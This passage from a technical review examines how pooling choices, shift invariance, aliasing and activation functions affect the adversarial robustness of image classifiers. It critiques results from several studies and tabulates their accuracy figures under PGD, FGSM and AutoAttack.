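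Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, also favour average pooling, but they study a different layer, the global pooling layer between the last convolution and the classifier.

Their theory concerns random noise. Suppose the noise changes each position of an H × W feature map independently, with mean zero, and let r be the width of the range of possible changes. With probability at least 1 − p, the average of the map then changes by less than

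r · √(ln(2/p) / (2HW)).

For p = 5%, this limit for average pooling is 0.34r for a 4 × 4 map and 0.17r for an 8 × 8 map, so the average is more stable on larger maps. For max pooling, the corresponding limit is r · √(ln √(2HW)) / p, which grows with map size. Xu and colleagues conclude that average pooling suits large maps and max pooling suits small ones.

However, the limit for max pooling is uninformative. No position can change by more than r, so the maximum can't either, yet the limit is 26r for a 4 × 4 map and 31r for an 8 × 8 map. It exceeds r for any map with at least four positions, whatever p is. The limit for average pooling is informative only about noise, because independent changes tend to cancel in an average. An attacker can try to push every position in the same direction, and then a larger map gives no protection. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that real feature maps rarely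 meet the independence assumption.

Their experiments are more useful. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against stability under attack. They also varied the strides of the network's four stages, which changes the size of the final feature map. The attack was PGD with 20 steps and l∞ changes of up to 8/255. The table gives accuracy in percent, first on unaltered images and then under attack.

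| Strides | Final map | Average pooling | Max pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-2-2-2 | 2 × 2 | 78.53 / 49.05 | 79.36 / 47.30 |
| 1-2-2-2 (standard) | 4 × 4 | 82.56 / 53.50 | 81.49 / 53.29 |
| 1-1-2-2 | 8 × 8 | 84.13 / 55.37 | 81.12 / 52.87 |
| 1-1-1-2 | 16 × 16 | 82.65 / 54.96 | 78.59 / 50.17 |

Xu and colleagues describe the two kinds of pooling as interchangeable in the first two rows. This description fits the standard network better than the first row, because the gap under attack is 0.2 points for the standard network and almost 2 points in the first row. Average pooling leads more clearly on the larger maps, but much of this lead comes from higher accuracy without an attack. Of the images each network had classified correctly, the attack failed on 65.8% with average pooling and 65.2% with max pooling in the 8 × 8 row, and on 66.5% and 63.8% in the 16 × 16 row.

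The size of the final map can't be the whole explanation either. Strides of 1-2-2-1, 1-2-1-2 and 1-1-2-2 all produce 8 × 8 maps, but with average pooling, the share of predictions that stayed the same under attack was 55.72%, 56.51% and 57.11% respectively, compared with 55.67% for the standard network. The 1-2-2-1 network had four times as many positions before the pooling layer as the standard network, yet its share was only 0.05 percentage points higher. Keeping the maps large from an earlier stage helped more.

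The 1-1-2-2 design also improved accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger test, from 49.71% to 51.24% with TRADES and from 52.76% to 54.14% with DAJAT, a more recent training method. Xu and colleagues repeated the training five times and found significant improvements for nearly all the methods they tried. They do not report repeating the comparison between max and average pooling.

### Max pooling or a strided convolution

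Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, reach a more favourable view of max pooling. They took networks that use it, replaced the pooling layers with convolutions that produce maps of the same size, and retrained. They used ordinary training, attacked the networks with FGSM, and averaged each result over three runs.

Their main test used a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with four max-pooling layers. The first three had 2 × 2 windows and the last had a 4 × 4 window. The table gives accuracy in percent.

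| Design | Weights, millions | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max pooling | 4.7 | 94.5 | 90.0 | 62.0 | 38.0 |
| Convolutions with the same windows | 10.2 | 93.4 | 88.7 | 62.7 | 37.0 |
| 1 × 1 convolutions | 5.3 | 87.5 | 82.0 | 49.6 | 26.1 |
| Strides in the existing convolutions | 4.9 | 89.2 | 83.9 | 54.9 | 29.5 |

The network with max pooling beats two of the three replacements and ties with the largest. In the two weaker replacements, a 1 × 1 convolution with a stride of 4 replaces the final pooling layer and uses only one of the 16 positions in the 4 × 4 map. These networks are already 5 to 7 points less accurate before any attack, which accounts for most of the gap at ε = 0.01.

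The replacement that uses every position performs as well as max pooling. Matoba and colleagues consider its size a drawback, since it has more than twice as many weights. About three quarters of the extra weights come from the final layer, where a 4 × 4 convolution across 512 channels has over four million weights. Average pooling would need no weights, but they didn't test it.

Results on a LeNet-style network are mixed. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, the version with strided convolutions had slightly higher accuracy under attack than the max-pooling version (46.0% against 45.6%), but it was less accurate on unaltered images. At ε = 0.3, the max-pooling version led by three percentage points. On MNIST at ε = 2, the max-pooling version kept 84.9% accuracy and the strided version 71.1%.

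These values of ε can't be on the usual scale, where pixel values run from 0 to 1. On that scale, a change of 1 could turn black into white, yet the MNIST network with max pooling still classified 98.3% of the images correctly at ε = 1. The results therefore can't be compared with those obtained elsewhere at ε = 8/255.

Matoba and colleagues suggest that max pooling helps because the output can change in only one direction, through the largest value in the window. The apparent benefit may be partly an effect of the attack used. Suppose a window contains 0.90 and 0.85, and an attacker who can change each value by 0.2 wants to lower the maximum. The gradient reaches only the 0.90, so FGSM lowers it to 0.70 and leaves the 0.85 unchanged, and the maximum falls by only 0.05. PGD recomputes the gradient after each small step, so it could lower the 0.85 as well once that became the largest value,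 and the maximum would fall by 0.2. With average pooling or a strided convolution, the gradient reaches every value from the start, so a single step does more damage.

### Why the experiments disagree

| | Layers that differ | Training | Attack | Most robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues | three 2 × 2 layers inside the network | ordinary | not named | average pooling |
| Xu and colleagues | the last pooling layer | TRADES | PGD, 20 steps | average pooling, or nearly a tie |
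| Matoba and colleagues | all pooling layers | ordinary | FGSM | max pooling, tied with the largest replacement |

The results conflict less than they seem to, because Matoba and colleagues never tested average pooling and so don't contradict the other two on that point. The studies overlap on max pooling and strides. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ranked both below average pooling, and Matoba and colleagues found that max pooling did better than two weak replacements and as well as a fair one.

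Attack strength could also change the ranking. The example with 0.90 and 0.85 suggests that FGSM makes max pooling look more robust than it is, and testing the same networks with PGD would show by how much. Networks trained without adversarial examples lose nearly all their accuracy under PGD at 8/255, so comparisons between them measure small differences in fragility. Adversarial training may remove a difference that pooling would otherwise make. The choice of norm even changed which of the two earlier MNIST LeNets, with and without max pooling, was harder to attack.

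Zhao and Li (2020), in *Exploiting Vulnerability of Pooling in Convolutional Neural Networks by Strict Layer-Output Manipulation*, argue that pooling is more vulnerable than convolution or activation layers. They base this partly on counting unknowns. If a convolution has fewer than four filters per input channel, 2 × 2 pooling after it leaves fewer outputs than inputs, so many different images produce the same pooled values. The count is correct, but a convolution with a stride of 2 leaves just as few outputs. The existence of images that the network can't tell apart is also a separate problem from small changes to an image altering the network's answer.

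### Pooling in transformers

An image transformer cuts the picture into patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. Many designs pool the tokens before classification, much as a convolutional network pools its last feature maps.

*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) bounds how much a small input change can move the pooled result. The bounds for different pooling methods differ only in one factor. For n tokens with D numbers each, this factor is 1/√n for average pooling, 1 for using a single token, √n for the sum, and √min(n, D) for max pooling. With 100 tokens of at least 100 numbers each, the factors are 0.1, 1, 10 and 10, respectively.

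The factor for max pooling comes from measuring a change by the spectral norm of the table of token values. Under the plain l2 norm of all the values, max pooling over tokens has a Lipschitz constant of 1, as does max pooling over non-overlapping windows. This makes its bound ten times as large as that of average pooling, rather than a hundred times.

Ennadir and colleagues checked the bounds with Gaussian noise. Average pooling stayed stable and sum pooling was very sensitive, but random noise isn't optimized toward the worst direction. Xu and colleagues instead used the same PGD attack as before on a small vision transformer with TRADES-style training.

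| Version | Average pooling, under attack | Max pooling, under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 8 × 8 patches | 34.15 | 33.03 |
| 4 × 4 patches | 36.12 | 31.95 |
| Image enlarged twofold | 37.45 | 34.03 |

Average pooling scores higher in every row. It also scores 1.4 to 4.3 points higher on unaltered images, so part of the gap again reflects ordinary accuracy.

The last row seems to conflict with the finding that vulnerability grows with image size, probably because the two studies give the attacker different control over the pixels. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images by copying pixels, gradients and vulnerability increased, but their attacker could change each copied pixel separately. Xu and colleagues treat the enlargement as a change to the network, so their attacker presumably still controls only the original 3,072 numbers. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also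 found that adversarial training weakens the effect of image size and can eventually remove it.

### Can shift invariance make a network fragile?

A classifier is shift invariant if moving the image horizontally or vertically never changes its prediction. Convolutions followed by global pooling have this property if the image wraps around at its edges. Real networks are only approximately shift invariant because they pad with zeros and use strides.

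Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, show how shift invariance can reduce robustness using a problem with only two training images. Both images are grey (0) except for one pixel in the same place, which is white (1) in one image and black (−1) in the other. A linear classifier can use that pixel alone, in which case an attacker must change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

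A shift-invariant linear classifier must classify the image correctly wherever the dot is. Let w be its weights, scaled to an l2 norm of 1. Averaged over all positions of the dot, the white-dot image scores (sum of w)/d, where d is the number of pixels, and the black-dot image scores minus that. The sum of w is at most √d, reached when all the weights are equal. The gap between the classes is therefore at most 2/√d, and the boundary is at most 1/√d away.

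For a 28 × 28 image, that distance is 1/28, or about 0.036. An attacker can reduce the sum of the pixels from 1 to 0 by subtracting 1/784 from each one, a change nobody would see. The contrast is greater under l∞, where the distance is 0.0013 for the shift-invariant classifier and 1 for the other.

Singla and colleagues then prove that infinitely wide two-layer networks without bias terms learn exactly these two boundaries, provided the convolutional network ends in global average pooling. Trained networks behaved the same way on the two images. Altering the convolutional network's prediction took an image change of size roughly 1/√d, while altering the fully connected network's prediction took a change close to 1.

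Shift invariance alone doesn't force this result. Consider a classifier that adds the largest pixel value to the smallest and outputs "white" if the total is positive. It is shift invariant, and a network can compute it with two filters and global max pooling. For the white-dot image the total is 1. The smallest successful attack lowers the dot to 0.5 and another pixel to −0.5, an l2 change of 0.71 for any image size. No shift-invariant classifier can do better on both images, because a white dot in one place and a black dot in another are only 1.41 apart. Average pooling can also avoid the problem if a ReLU with a threshold first removes small values. The fragility in the example comes from the decision boundary learned in training, and invariance only reduces the best achievable l2 robustness from 1 to 0.71.

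On real data, Singla and colleagues varied the shift invariance of a small MNIST network with a single convolution of 1,000 filters, each 28 × 28 pixels. They changed only how far the image wrapped around at its edges. Without wrapping, the network is fully connected, and it gave the same answer after a random shift 18% of the time, compared with 98% with the most wrapping. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks. This is the cleanest of their tests because the filter size stayed the same throughout.

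They also constructed data for which the effect reverses. The table gives the average l2 distance to an adversarial example with 50 training examples per class.

| Training data | Fully connected | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors at right angles | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Sine and cosine waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

Shifting a random vector produces vectors in many new directions, and the shifted classes crowd together. A shifted sine wave is still a mixture of the same sine and cosine, so shifting it adds no new directions. In a further test with fully connected networks, the gap between the classes predicted robustness better than the number of directions did.

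### Aliasing and low-pass pooling

Shrinking a grid can make fine patterns look like coarse ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, the row 4, 2, 4, 2 alternates around a mean of 3. Keeping every second value gives 4, 4, but shifting the row by one position first gives 2, 2, so the alternation has become a change in overall brightness. This happens when the kept samples are too far apart to represent the finest pattern.

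An attacker could exploit subsampling that keeps every second value by raising every second value by 0.1 and lowering the others by 0.1. This leaves the mean unchanged but moves every kept value by 0.1 in the same direction.

FLC pooling, a method by Grabinski and colleagues, removes such patterns before shrinking the map. It uses the Fourier transform to split a feature map into frequencies, keeps the lower half in each direction, and transforms these back into a smaller map. For the row above, it gives 3, 3 with or without the shift. Average pooling gives the same result here, but it only weakens some other fine patterns that FLC pooling removes.

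FLC pooling is linear, so bound propagation could handle it exactly. But each output depends on the whole map, which would remove the zero coefficients that reduce the computation needed to verify convolutions. On larger maps, some of its weights are also negative, which raises its l∞ Lipschitz constant above 1.

With ordinary training, FLC pooling improved robustness only slightly. Accuracy under PGD at 1/255 rose from 7.15% to 10.00%, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.08% to 94.66%. The network with FLC pooling gave consistent answers under shifts 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.5% for the standard one. Greater consistency went with slightly more robustness here, so the link that Singla and colleagues describe between greater consistency and lower robustness isn't a general rule.

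The large gains appeared with FGSM training, which uses one-step attacks because they are fast to compute. This training often causes catastrophic overfitting, in which the network learns to resist FGSM at the attack size used in training but loses its robustness to everything else. Grabinski and colleagues compared six versions on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The first four columns are for the 18-layer network, and the last is for a wide 28-layer one.

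| Downsampling | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD | AutoAttack | AutoAttack, wide network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.81 | 90.37 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Standard, stopped early | 82.88 | 61.71 | 11.82 | 3.76 | 28.54 |
| Blur | 86.24 | 78.36 | 1.33 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Adaptive blur | 90.35 | 77.39 | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Wavelet | 85.02 | 64.16 | 12.13 | 5.92 | 0.00 |
| FLC | 84.81 | 58.25 | 38.41 | 36.69 | 38.37 |

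On the 18-layer network, FLC pooling has the lowest accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, but the highest under AutoAttack.

The networks with blurring or wavelets collapsed even though both methods reduce aliasing, so either removing only part of the aliasing isn't enough or aliasing is only one of the causes. On CIFAR-100, where no network collapsed, accuracy under AutoAttack rose only from 11.13% to 15.40%, which suggests that much of the CIFAR-10 gain comes from avoiding the collapse.

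Multi-step training also avoids the collapse, but it takes longer. In a separate table, Grabinski and colleagues list 40.35% accuracy under attack for standard PGD training and 38.41% for FGSM training with FLC pooling. The column is labelled AutoAttack, but its figures for the FGSM networks are the PGD figures above. Each pass through the data took 115 seconds with PGD training and 35 seconds with FGSM training and FLC pooling. On ImageNet at 4/255, a ResNet-50 with FLC pooling and FGSM training reached 27.29%, compared with 26.24% for an earlier FGSM-trained network and 34.96% for the best network with multi-step training. So far, FLC pooling has been useful mainly for making fast training more dependable.

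A sharp cut between kept and discarded frequencies can leave ripples in the smaller map. In *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, Grabinski and Keuper (2023) modify FLC pooling to suppress these ripples. They report that, even without adversarial training, the change makes networks more robust to attacks and to common corruptions such as noise and blur, with similar accuracy on unaltered images.

### Smooth activations and whole architectures

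The argument for smooth activations also concerns gradients. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so an attack that follows gradients can miss a neuron whose input is just below zero. If the input is −0.01, the slope is 0, and the gradient predicts that raising the input by 0.1 will have no effect, but the output rises by 0.09. Swish, which is x times the sigmoid of x, has a slope of about 0.495 at the same point, so the gradient predicts a rise of 0.050, close to the true rise of 0.052.

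More accurate gradients make the attacks used in training stronger, so the network learns from harder examples. They also help an attacker after training, and they don't limit how much a change in the input can change the network's output. Swish's maximum slope is about 1.1, slightly higher than ReLU's.

Xu and colleagues cite work by Dai and colleagues on PSSiLU, a variant of Swish whose shape the network adjusts during training. It increased robustness significantly when extra training images were available. Because PSSiLU is both smooth and learnable, that result doesn't isolate the effect of smoothness. They also cite Peng and colleagues, who searched exhaustively through combinations of network modules and reached the best robustness known at the time. Such a search can find a good combination without showing how much any single component contributes.

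Comparisons of whole architectures are even harder to interpret, because the networks differ in depth, pooling, normalisation and accuracy as well as in shift invariance. Singla and colleagues tested standard ImageNet networks with ordinary training and found that AlexNet, an early design with large fully connected layers, was more robust to PGD than VGG and ResNet networks. It was also the least consistent under shifts, at 78% compared with over 85% for the others. Vision transformers were more robust but less consistent than the ResNets tested alongside them.

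Adversarial training reverses the AlexNet result on CIFAR-10. With ordinary training, Singla and colleagues found AlexNet more robust than ResNets on this dataset too. When Xu and colleagues used adversarial training, AlexNet reached 36.57% accuracy under PGD and ResNet-18 reached 53.50%. Removing the stride from AlexNet's first stage raised its accuracy to 41.97%. Halving the early downsampling in VGG16, which is done by max pooling, also raised accuracy under attack, from 43.28% to 48.61%.
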